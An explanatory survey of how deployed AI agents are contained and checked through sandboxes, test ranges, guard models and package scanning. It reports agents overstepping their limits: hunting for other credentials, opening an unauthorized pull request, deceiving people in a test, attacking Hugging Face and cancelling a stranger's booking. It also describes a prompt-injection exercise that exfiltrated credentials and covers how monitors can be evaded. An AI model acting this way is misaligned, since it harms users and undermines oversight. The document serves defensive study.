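# Sandboxes, test ranges, guard models and shared scanning for deployed AI agents: what each can establish about safety

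## What is being verified, and with what

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out through a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Agents write software, search the web and administer computers, sometimes for hours without a person watching each step. An agent that can run commands can also delete files, leak passwords or attack other machines, so the laboratories that build agents and the firms that use them put safeguards around them.

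Four safeguards are in common use. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and machines an agent can reach. A test range is a simulated network or workplace in which testers give an agent a task, then record and score its actions. A guard model is a second model that checks the agent's inputs, actions or reasoning and flags or blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. A scanner inspects third-party software supplied to agents, looking for known flaws or signs of malice. In shared scanning, one service does this for many users.

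People describe sandboxes, test ranges, guard models and shared scanning as ways to verify that an agent is safe, but that can mean very different things. A sandbox, for example, limits the damage an agent can do without showing whether the agent is careful.

### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request, such as fixing a bug in how a program reads dates. The software around the model combines the developer's request, a list of tools and a description of the sandbox into one text, the prompt. The model replies with either a message for the developer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message and no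 tool call. The full record of the run (instructions, tool calls, results, and reasoning where it is visible) is called its trajectory. Because each output is added to the prompt, text the agent reads early in a run can still affect what it does much later.

The agent starts by reading the repository, the project's store of code and documents. The sandbox determines which files it can open, and a guard model can screen the text before the agent reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, uses a probe to scan file contents, web pages and command output. If a passage looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning before the agent reads it. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, instead removes hidden text, such as comments that a web page would not display, from what users send to its Copilot agent.

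The fix needs a newer date library, so the agent downloads one. The sandbox restricts such downloads with an egress allowlist, a list of the network destinations that code inside it may contact. The default list in GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* lets the agent fetch such packages, and if the firewall blocks a request, a warning appears in the agent's finished proposal. GitHub also uses shared scanning, which compares each new package with a common database of reported malware and serious vulnerabilities and so can't detect problems that nobody has reported. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extends this check to code that Claude and Codex write on the platform.

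The developer may also have given the agent components from a registry, a public catalogue of add-ons. A component can be a skill, which packages instructions and code for a type of task, or an MCP server, a program that offers tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Scanners also inspect these components, which matters because a sandbox does not always cover them. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its built-in shell tool and that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

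Next the agent runs the project's tests, which executes whatever code the repository and the new package contain. A guard model can check the command before it runs. Claude Code's guard skips read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, but it checks shell commands and most other actions, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. However, a harmless-looking command can start a harmful program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the company's attack-testing team, explains that software that checks commands can no longer monitor a process once it has started, whereas operating system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it began.

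Finally, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the project. GitHub automatically analyzes the code and searches it for passwords and other secrets. GitHub's Copilot agent can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own work. A person has to do that, and where the project's rules require an approval, the person who asked for the change cannot give it.

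Test ranges are used before any of this, when a developer or an outside tester gives the agent comparable work in a simulated setting. The *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity range as a controlled network that mimics real systems, in which the agent works through many steps towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data.

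### Where the harm comes from

If the developer returns to find that the agent has wiped a shared database, the damage alone does not reveal the cause. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticises earlier lists of agent risks for mixing up causes and effects. For example, they list "prompt injection" and "unauthorized access" as alternatives, although unauthorized access is an effect that an injection can lead to. Four causes matter here.

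The agent may simply make a mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a disposable test copy or picking the wrong target. Anthropic describes a session in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else.

An outsider may have planted instructions in something the agent read, which is called indirect prompt injection. NVIDIA treats it as the primary threat to coding agents. The planted text can be in a repository, a pull request, a project's history, a file of standing instructions for agents or an MCP server's response. Coding agents commonly run with the same permissions as their user, so whoever steers the agent can do much of what the user can.

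A malicious component is different because its own code can do the damage once the agent calls it, without the model following any malicious instruction. The distinction is not strict, since a component may also carry an injection in its description or its output, and *AgentDoG* counts both among the risks from tools. The practical difference is that somebody had the chance to inspect the component before installing it.

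The last source is an agent that understands its goal and has not been tampered with, but goes beyond what anyone authorized to pursue its task. Anthropic calls this "overeager" behaviour and gives the example of an agent that met a login error and began looking for other credentials without asking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, opened a public pull request on GitHub. The outside project's own instructions asked for contributions in that form, so overreach can be hard to distinguish from a mistake about whose instructions to follow. In July 2026, agents in an AISI test went much further and tried to deceive real people to finish an exercise.

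Anthropic lists a misaligned model, one with a goal of its own, as a separate case and writes that it does not currently see this in practice. The motive matters a great deal for predicting what an agent will do next week under less supervision, but it hardly matters for a guard that blocks a dangerous command, because the command is equally dangerous whatever the motive.

### Three things "safe" can mean

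*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) explains the main ways to argue that an AI system is safe by comparing them to reasons a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is an infant, does not steal, or is in jail. Applied to an agent, these become the claims that it cannot do the harm, that it tends not to, or that its developers' restrictions would contain the harm if it tried. The paper adds a fourth, deference to a trustworthy AI adviser, which it describes as far out of reach for the systems of the time. In ordinary speech a jailed robber "cannot" steal either, but the first claim, unlike the third, does not depend on the restrictions holding.

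A sandbox supports the claim that an agent is contained. If it works, it limits the damage from the agent's mistakes and from attacks that reach the agent, whether the agent is careful or reckless. That makes it useful, but it also makes an uneventful month in a sandbox weak evidence about the agent's inclinations. A guard model also supports containment, but only with some probability, because it has to recognise harm to stop it. Its logs may also provide some evidence about the agent's tendencies.

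Test ranges can provide evidence on either of the other claims, depending on what the testers do. If they push an agent as hard as they can towards an attack and it still fails, that is evidence that it cannot carry out the attack. They can also give it an easy opportunity to cause harm, and if it declines, they have evidence that it tends to avoid harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety arguments would rest on evidence of inability and that growing capabilities would undermine them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra may have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. For systems of that kind, safety arguments have to rest on tendency and containment instead.

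Scanning fits none of the three well because it examines an agent's components rather than the agent itself. A clean scan makes one source of harm less likely, but the agent may still misread a request or use sound tools to exceed its authority.

OpenAI divides its own work similarly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company uses monitoring to detect worrying behaviour, alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to make such behaviour less likely, and security to limit what a model can reach.

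To defend such claims formally, a developer writes a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and other industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that structured safety documentation should be in place before any frontier training run continues. It treats the full safety case as an aspiration, however, and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

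### Counting catches and false alarms

A guard model or scanner has to recognise harm, and three measures describe how well it does so. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful.

Anthropic reports that its guard for Claude Code missed 17% of a set of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls. Suppose those rates held for an agent fleet that takes 100,000 actions, and suppose that 100 of the actions are harmful (an invented figure). The counts would be roughly these:

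| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

Recall is 83 out of 100, or 83%. The false-alarm rate is 400 out of 99,900, or 0.4%. Precision is 83 out of 483, or only 17%. The guard flags a small share of harmless actions, but there are so many of them that about five of every six alarms are false. If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, the same guard would have a precision of about 68%. So a precision figure means little to a user whose agents misbehave at a different rate from those in the test.

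A study can easily report one of these measures without the others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study the company ran on its own product, in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their usual requests for permission. The testers refused 143 of these commands, a recall of 14%, while the guard blocked 937 of the same commands, a recall of 89%. Because all 1,053 commands were dangerous, the counts yield no false-alarm rate and no meaningful precision.

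### In the laboratory and at work

A laboratory testing an unreleased model and a firm running agents in its accounts department use much the same equipment, because both run a model in a loop with tools on computers that hold something worth protecting. Anthropic's staff, for example, work by default with the guard that the company sells to customers.

These tests run under conditions that a customer would not normally meet, though, and this affects what any result means. AISI tests for the most a model can do, so in its July 2026 evaluation it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattack. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible by legitimate means. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*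 also points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

A customer's agent works with live data, including real source code and credentials. Anthropic's internal log of misbehaving agents includes an attempt to alter the structure of a production database. A firm can't easily isolate such an agent, because the agent has to download packages and reach company services to be useful. People also review an agent's actions less carefully than the permission prompts suggest. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 97% of those prompts.

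The two settings therefore rely on different claims. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is least certain, and increasingly on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to more of the world. Safety in deployment thus depends more on the agent's tendencies, which tests can miss. OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model after it behaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and the company accepts that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use.

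The value of the safeguards depends on four disputed questions. Can a sandbox contain an agent that is skilled at finding software flaws? Do guard models and scanners catch enough of what is harmful without raising too many false alarms? Do checks on an agent or component before use predict how it will behave in use? Do several imperfect safeguards provide strong protection together, or do they tend to fail on the same cases?

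## The case for isolating the agent

To do harm, an agent must get a computer process to write a file, contact a server or use a password. A sandbox can block that action, whatever prompted it. People who favour isolation add that a sandbox is ordinary security engineering, so engineers can inspect and test it without understanding the model.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prepared prompt. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. There was little for a guard model to detect, because the instruction came from the legitimate user and Anthropic's model-level defences start from what the user wants. The company concludes that only the environment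 could have prevented this, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the connection.

A model-level defence also misses some attacks, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that on one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time when the attacker had a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted them. A network rule that denies a connection denies it on every attempt, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the software that enforces the rule.

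Security engineers have long experience of looking for such flaws. They can read the sandbox's code and settings, attempt each forbidden operation, and repeat the attempts after every update. Anthropic has published the source code of Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders can do this. It also reports that the standard isolation software it uses, which well-resourced attackers had tested for years before agents existed, has been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself. Maturity is therefore a much weaker reason to trust a sandbox's custom parts. Passing every test also does not rule out a flaw that nobody thought to test for, which is why UK AISI released a benchmark in March 2026 that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes.

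Isolating an agent can also reduce how many actions its user has to approve. Claude Code originally required users to approve every file write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic then added a sandbox that permits writes inside the project folder and denies network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

### What separates the agent from the machine

Programs on an ordinary computer access the disk and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making requests called system calls. A program that takes over the kernel can ignore every restriction the kernel enforces. Isolation technologies therefore differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach.

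The lightest method runs the agent's commands as normal processes and has the kernel refuse some of their requests. Claude Code does this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Containers, which much server software runs in, use related Linux features. The kernel gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and other processes, and limits how much processor time and memory they can use. In both designs the agent shares the host's kernel, so the user has to trust the whole kernel, and one serious flaw in it may let the agent out. These sandboxes start quickly and slow programs down very little. The main compatibility problem is that a tool fails if it needs a file or connection outside the boundary, and someone then has to grant an exception.

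Allowing some commands to run outside the sandbox creates a weakness. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run without restrictions.

A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the agent and the host. The best-known example, gVisor, intercepts the agent's system calls and handles most of them itself, so the agent's code reaches much less of the host kernel. Perot and Chen (2026) note in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, an article from the gVisor project, that administrator rights inside gVisor do not imply any such rights on the host. The user has to trust gVisor and the part of the host kernel it still uses.

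Intercepting system calls takes time, and programs that make many of them slow down most. gVisor also does not behave exactly like Linux. Perot and Chen ran three agents, their models, a web browser and a chat server inside it, which shows how much software now works there. But they needed extra settings to run Docker, a container system, and had to assign fixed network addresses to one group of containers because the usual name lookup failed. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for the code that Claude writes and runs in the claude.ai chat product.

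A microVM gives the agent its own complete kernel. The processor's virtualization features keep the microVM's memory separate from the host's, and the microVM has only a few simulated devices, which leaves less code to attack. Firecracker runs microVMs, and Kata Containers puts each container inside one so that existing container tools keep working. An agent that takes over the kernel inside a microVM still needs a flaw in the processor or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the host, so the user has to trust both. Starting another operating system takes time and memory, and the server must support hardware virtualization, which not every rented cloud machine does.

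Isolation caused other problems for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which first ran entirely inside a full virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop onto the host and left only code execution inside. It judges that this reduced security only slightly, since the virtual machine still restricts any code the agent runs. It also moved out locally installed MCP servers, some of which have to work with other programs on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which of these servers to trust, as they would with any other installed software.

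The strongest separation gives the agent a physical computer that runs nothing else. The agent shares no kernel or hypervisor with anything valuable, so its isolation depends on the hardware, its network connections and the people who move files in and out. This is expensive, because the machine stands idle between jobs and is slower to copy or reset than a virtual one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, puts dedicated hardware at the top of a four-level scale of compute isolation in interim advice published in August 2026. The lowest level is an agent that runs alongside other work with no isolation. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust choice for particularly risky activities. The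 agency also recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings, since an agent might find a weakness in any one layer.

The amount of isolation an agent needs depends on the task. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), written by a security engineer, argues that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for a coding agent on a developer's computer, but that tests of cyberattack skills require a whole system of controls, preferably one the tester has built.

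UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, released in August 2025, gives testers a set of plug-ins for Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for evaluating models. When the model under test calls a tool, for instance to run code, Inspect carries out the action inside a sandbox. UK AISI lists several types of sandbox that testers can choose from, including virtual machines on Amazon's cloud or a tester's own Proxmox server, and containers hosted by the company Modal. According to UK AISI, Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly because secure sandboxes would have taken months to build. That is evidence that Inspect is convenient, but it is little evidence of how well any of these sandboxes resists an attack.

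### Files, networks and credentials

Even a perfect microVM leaves a lot open, because a useful agent needs project files, some network access and usually a few passwords. NVIDIA's attack-testing team in fact classes a separate kernel as merely recommended, while it requires limits on the network and on file writes. These are its three required and six recommended controls:

| Boundary | Required | Recommended |
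|---|---|---|
| Network | Block connections to arbitrary sites | |
| Files | Block writes outside the project folder; block writes to configuration files anywhere | Block reads outside the project folder |
| Compute | | Use virtualization to give the sandbox its own kernel; sandbox the whole programming environment and everything it starts |
| Credentials | | Supply secrets by injection, without showing them to the agent |
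| Approval | | Ask the user each time an action would cross a boundary |
| Upkeep | | Clear out sandboxes so that code and secrets do not pile up |

This ranking makes sense for the threat NVIDIA has in mind, a coding agent hijacked by planted text. An attacker who can already make the agent send files anywhere doesn't need a kernel flaw. A laboratory testing how well a model breaks into computers has more reason to start with the kernel.

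The rules also cover file writes, because some files outside the project folder run automatically, for example whenever the user opens a terminal. An agent that can edit them can plant a command that later runs outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions. Agent configuration files are dangerous for the same reason, since they can define commands that run at set moments, and they may also change what the agent is allowed to do. NVIDIA therefore wants users to make such edits by hand, without the tool even offering an "approve" button.

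Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that allowed code to run before the user had agreed to trust the project. It responded by making Claude Code read a project's settings only after the user had agreed. In Cowork, Anthropic also lets users choose whether the agent can only read a folder, read and change its contents, or read and change them without deleting anything.

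NVIDIA and the NCSC both recommend an allowlist for outbound network traffic, and NVIDIA adds a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that individual users cannot override. The NCSC's scale for network access has four levels, from the lowest, where the agent can reach anything, to the highest, where it has no external network and uses a locally hosted model.

The protection an allowlist gives depends heavily on how it is enforced. A filter in the kernel or hypervisor can check the address of each connection but not its contents. A proxy, a program that relays traffic between the sandbox and the outside, can also decrypt a request and check what it does, so it can allow reading from a site while blocking uploads. But a proxy enforces the allowlist only if all traffic has to pass through it. Some sandboxes only list the proxy's address in a setting, and any program inside can ignore the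 setting and connect directly. Even a sound allowlist permits more than it seems to. Anthropic now regards allowing a domain as granting every function that the domain offers.

Credentials present a different problem, because the agent may need to use a password that it should never see. To download a private package, for example, the agent sends a request with a placeholder where the password should be. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the request, inserts the real password and sends it on. An injected instruction cannot make the agent reveal the password, because the agent does not have it. Docker's documentation for its own commercial sandbox describes a similar arrangement for SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines. Programs in the sandbox can ask the host to sign a message with the key, but the key stays on the host.

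While the agent has access, it can still do anything the credential allows. If the hidden password permits deleting the package, the agent can delete it through the proxy unless the proxy also checks for deletions. The NCSC therefore advises organizations to give each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires and credentials that expire as soon as is practical. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, receives a limited token for each session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from CrowdStrike, another security vendor, recommends running riskier agents in separate cloud accounts with their own restricted identities.

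### Approvals and records

Limits on access do little to prevent a harmful action that the agent is allowed to take, such as deleting a table in a database it maintains. The usual safeguard in such cases is to ask a person first. The NCSC distinguishes between agents that need a person's approval for every action, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and agents that work without human review. For higher-risk uses, it wants human oversight combined with technical controls.

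Anthropic found that the more approval prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each, so asking too often defeats the purpose. NVIDIA tries to keep approvals rare by sorting actions into tiers. Some actions are always forbidden, even if the user approves them. Reading and writing in the project folder needs no approval, except for configuration files. The organization can permit particular exceptions in advance. Anything else requires the user's consent every time, because NVIDIA considers a single approval for all later attempts inadequate. Anthropic goes further for Cowork and argues that administrators should set a fixed boundary, because the typical user can't be expected to judge a shell command.

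Records show what the agent did and what it tried to do. According to Turner, the NCSC wants organizations to keep the agent's transcripts and logs of access, proxy activity and network traffic, if possible in a form nobody can alter. Organizations should be able to read these records in near real time and to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program.

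Isolation can interfere with monitoring. When Anthropic offered Cowork to large companies, their security teams asked why their software could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept that software out. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Scoring a sandbox

With so many boundaries, a buyer learns very little from the word "sandboxed". georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* tries to make the term more precise by dividing a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and records. The project appeared in March 2026. Its author's page lists it as version 1.0, pending community review, with 26 products scored so far.

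Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A 0 means no enforcement. A 1 means the agent's processes can get around the restriction, as with a proxy they can ignore. A 2 means separate software enforces the restriction, and the agent cannot bypass it from inside but an operator can reconfigure it. A 3 means the kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session. A 4 means the hardware enforces it or the resource at risk is absent, as when a sandbox has no network device. A separate score from 0 to 3 records how finely the operator can adjust each control, and tags show which systems the sandbox runs on.

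The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, then uses fixed rules to map the layers to seven threats. Data exfiltration, stealing data by sending it out, counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score 2 or more. If only one or two do, it counts as partly addressed. A high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another, because any of the three can leak alone.

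Take an invented sandbox for coding agents:

| Layer | What the invented sandbox does | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Runs each session in a Firecracker microVM | 4 |
| Resources | Fixes the processor, memory and disk of each microVM | 4 |
| Files | Starts with a fresh file system and adds only the project folder | 4 |
| Network | Announces a proxy with an allowlist, which programs can ignore | 1 |
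| Credentials | Passes in only two approved tokens, which the agent can read | 2 |
| Actions | Blocks a list of dangerous commands | 1 |
| Records | Logs every command, file operation and tool call | 2 |

The microVM sandbox counts as addressing escape to the host. It only partly addresses exfiltration, because it scores 1 for network. The agent could read the two tokens, ignore the proxy and send the tokens anywhere. The sandbox does not address remote destruction, such as deleting a cloud database, because addressing that would require a score of at least 2 for both network and actions.

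Suppose the maker replaces the optional proxy with a filter in the host's kernel that applies the same allowlist. The network score rises to 3. Exfiltration, malicious packages (a threat that depends on files, network and records) and the agent reaching other machines all become addressed, and remote destruction becomes partly addressed. This fairly easy change improves the result for four of the seven threats and leaves the microVM as it was. georgebuilds thinks the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security.

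"Addressed" overstates the improvement, though, because the agent in the improved sandbox can still read both tokens and could send them to any destination on the allowlist. A score of 2 is also a modest requirement. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, estimates from public disclosures that the network boundary OpenAI's agents broke through before attacking Hugging Face in July 2026 would score about 2. He also points out that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and that its score for records does not measure how quickly an alarm reaches a person.

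The strength scale combines how hard a restriction is to break with how hard it is to switch off, so kernel restrictions on a normal process can score the same 3 as gVisor, although gVisor exposes less of the host kernel. Human approval receives no score because the person rather than the sandbox makes the decision.

A bigger problem is that nearly all the published scores were inferred from documentation, without hands-on testing, according to TechRadar. For instance, georgebuilds gives Claude Code a 3 for compute isolation, but the guide caps any layer with an escape hatch at 1, and Anthropic's own account describes a process that can run commands outside the sandbox. The difference may arise because the project scores products in their strongest configuration. A buyer who sees only the 3 would not know to ask which configuration was scored.

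The project includes a program, ast-probe, for checking a sandbox from the inside. It tries a range of operations and calculates scores from the results. A user can run it again after each change of settings, which is the kind of repeatable test that advocates of isolation have in mind. The probe has known errors: it may mistake some virtual machines for unprotected processes, and it cannot detect logging outside the sandbox. It is also designed to be harmless, so it checks whether known restrictions are in force but, unlike a skilled attacker, does not search for new flaws in the software that enforces them.

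## The case for watching the agent with a second model

Even a sandbox with top marks on every layer lets the agent use whatever access its user has granted. An assistant needs the user's mail and calendar, a coding agent needs permission to push code, and either can do serious harm with that access. People who favour guard models therefore argue that something has to judge each action in context by comparing it with what the user asked for.

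The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, gives an example from August 2026. An agent running on Claude was booking a gym class for its user when it cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. The gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling. CoSAI points out that no isolation boundary would have stopped this, because the agent had legitimate access to the booking system. Its permissions specified which functions it could call, but not whose reservations it could change.

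CoSAI's own remedy is a credential that states whose resources the agent may touch, and a program outside the agent that checks this on every call, rather than a guard model. Where a service supports such limits, they are more dependable than a model's judgement. But users can't fix a gym's software, and for many tasks nobody could write the rule in advance. Anthropic reports that when someone at the company asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Administrators sometimes need to grant that role, so a rule against it would block legitimate work. The choice was wrong only because the user had asked for read-only access, and Claude Code's guard blocked it for that reason.

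### What guards read and when they act

A guard can only stop harm that is visible in what it reads, and only if it reads it in time. The main kinds are:

| Guard | What it reads | When it acts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Requests, web pages, files and tool results | Before the agent reads them | Planted instructions, by removing them or warning the agent |
| Action gate | A proposed tool call, usually with the user's request | Before the call runs | That call |
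| Trajectory judge | All or part of a run | During or after the run | Later actions, if the run is still going |
| Reasoning monitor | The agent's written reasoning, usually with its actions | During or after the run | Later actions, or the next one if the agent has to wait |

An input classifier doesn't help when the agent makes its own mistake, as in the gym case. An action gate covers both mistakes and attacks, but it may miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Towards Policy-Compliant Agents* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent with a $200 limit. Each item it adds to the basket may be acceptable on its own even if the total exceeds the limit, so a guard has to keep track of earlier items to catch the violation.

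Reasoning monitors read the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. This can reveal problems that are unclear from the actions alone. During the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that its actions were arguably unauthorized, and then weighed that against its goal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs.

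*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several rival laboratories, also recommends the method, but warns that it lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. The method may also become less effective. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two imperfect indicators, a model's ability to reason without writing anything down and its ability to control what it writes. Better base models and some changes of architecture improved the ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and model-generated data could increase control over what is written. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

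Anthropic considers action gates and reasoning monitors complementary. An action gate doesn't depend on honest reasoning, so it can block a harmful command from a model that hides its intentions. A reasoning monitor can catch a model whose reasoning reveals a bad plan even though its actions look harmless.

### One command through a gate

Claude Code's gate applies fixed rules first, then a model. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent replied with a command to delete a batch of them from the shared server.

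The software first checks the command against fixed rules. It blocks the command if the user or the organization has forbidden such commands, and prompts the user if a rule requires it. Anthropic's documentation says these rules run before the model and apply whatever the model would have decided. Read-only tools and edits inside the project skip the model, since the user can review and undo a bad edit.

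Users can add their own rules for what to allow, but the gate suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands run without the model checking them. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had such a rule for a whole programming language, and another 5% allowed every shell command.

No fixed rule covers the delete command in this example, so the command goes to the model, along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. In a quick first pass, the model outputs only yes or no to blocking the command, and Anthropic instructs it to lean towards yes. Most actions get through this pass. If the output is yes, the model receives the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully. It then checks the command against more than twenty default block rules, which cover actions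 such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending data to a service the user never named. It also checks whether the command falls under a short list of exceptions, such as installing packages the project already lists, and whether the user authorized it.

Here the model should block the command. The deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's instructions also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If the user had named the shared branches to delete, the model could have allowed the same command. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the organization, even an explicit request is not enough, and the user has to leave this mode or run the command themselves.

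The agent receives the refusal with a reason, so it can delete only the local branches or ask the user what they meant. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the guard model because they could include a false claim that the user had approved a deletion, and the guard model might then allow it. It also withholds tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive through them. When Anthropic included both, the guard model did worse on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

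The drawback of withholding tool results is that the second model can't check where the agent got a detail such as a job number. In the gym case, a gate of this kind would have received the agent's cancellation request, but probably not the data showing whose reservation it was. It could still have blocked the call, since the user had asked to book a class and had not mentioned cancelling anything.

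Delegating work to a subagent creates a further problem, because the subagent's instructions come from the first agent but look like a user's request, so everything in them appears authorized. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the agent delegates it, while the real user's messages are still available for comparison. It also reviews the subagent's full history before returning the results, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, the first agent gets the results with a warning attached.

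### Building a guard

Anthropic built this gate from a general-purpose model, Sonnet 4.6, and a long prompt. Other developers train a small model for the job. *AgentDoG* describes a family of such models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which anyone can download. These models read a whole trajectory and label it unsafe if any step was unsafe, even if the agent's final message looks fine.

The project starts from a taxonomy of 8 sources of risk, 14 failure modes (ways the agent goes wrong) and 10 kinds of real-world harm. If an agent wipes a shared database because a web page contained a planted instruction, the source is indirect prompt injection, the failure mode is an unconfirmed or over-privileged action, and the harm is to the security and integrity of a system. If the agent wiped the database by mistake, the source would be an internal failure of the agent, which screening web pages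 would not prevent.

Real recordings of agents causing harm are scarce, so the developers generated their training data with language models. For each example, they picked one category from each part of the taxonomy and decided whether the agent would notice the risk or fall for it. A planning model then chose tools from a library of about 10,000 and wrote a task in which the risk would appear at a set point. Other models wrote the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs. The data set contains more than 100,000 of these trajectories.

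Automatic checks rejected about 48% of what the models produced, because of missing steps, malformed tool calls or stories that did not match their labels. An example labelled unsafe had to show the agent going wrong after the risk appeared, not just contain an attack. Some safe examples contain attacks that the agent recognised and resisted, so a guard that flagged every trajectory containing an attack would misclassify them.

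The developers then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on the trajectories and their labels. Given an unsafe trajectory and the taxonomy, the guard outputs the most likely source, failure mode and harm. In a separate part of the project, the developers try to trace a particular action back to the planning step, choice of tool or misread context behind it.

These diagnoses are best treated as leads for an investigator, because each training trajectory has one known source, which the developers put there, whereas a real incident can have several. The project's own benchmark, ATBench, comes from the same kind of generator, although it uses tools absent from the training data and people reviewed the hard cases. Good results on it show that the guard can cope with unfamiliar tools, but are weaker evidence that it can cope with the messier behaviour of real agents.

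An agent can also break its employer's rules without doing anything a general safety guard would recognise as harmful. Buying alcohol is fine on a shopping website, for example, but a company may forbid it in office purchasing. Wen and colleagues built PolicyGuard-4B for such cases. It reads a written policy and an agent's actions, then decides whether the agent violated the policy. When the researchers gave existing safety guards the same task, the guards often classified clear violations as safe.

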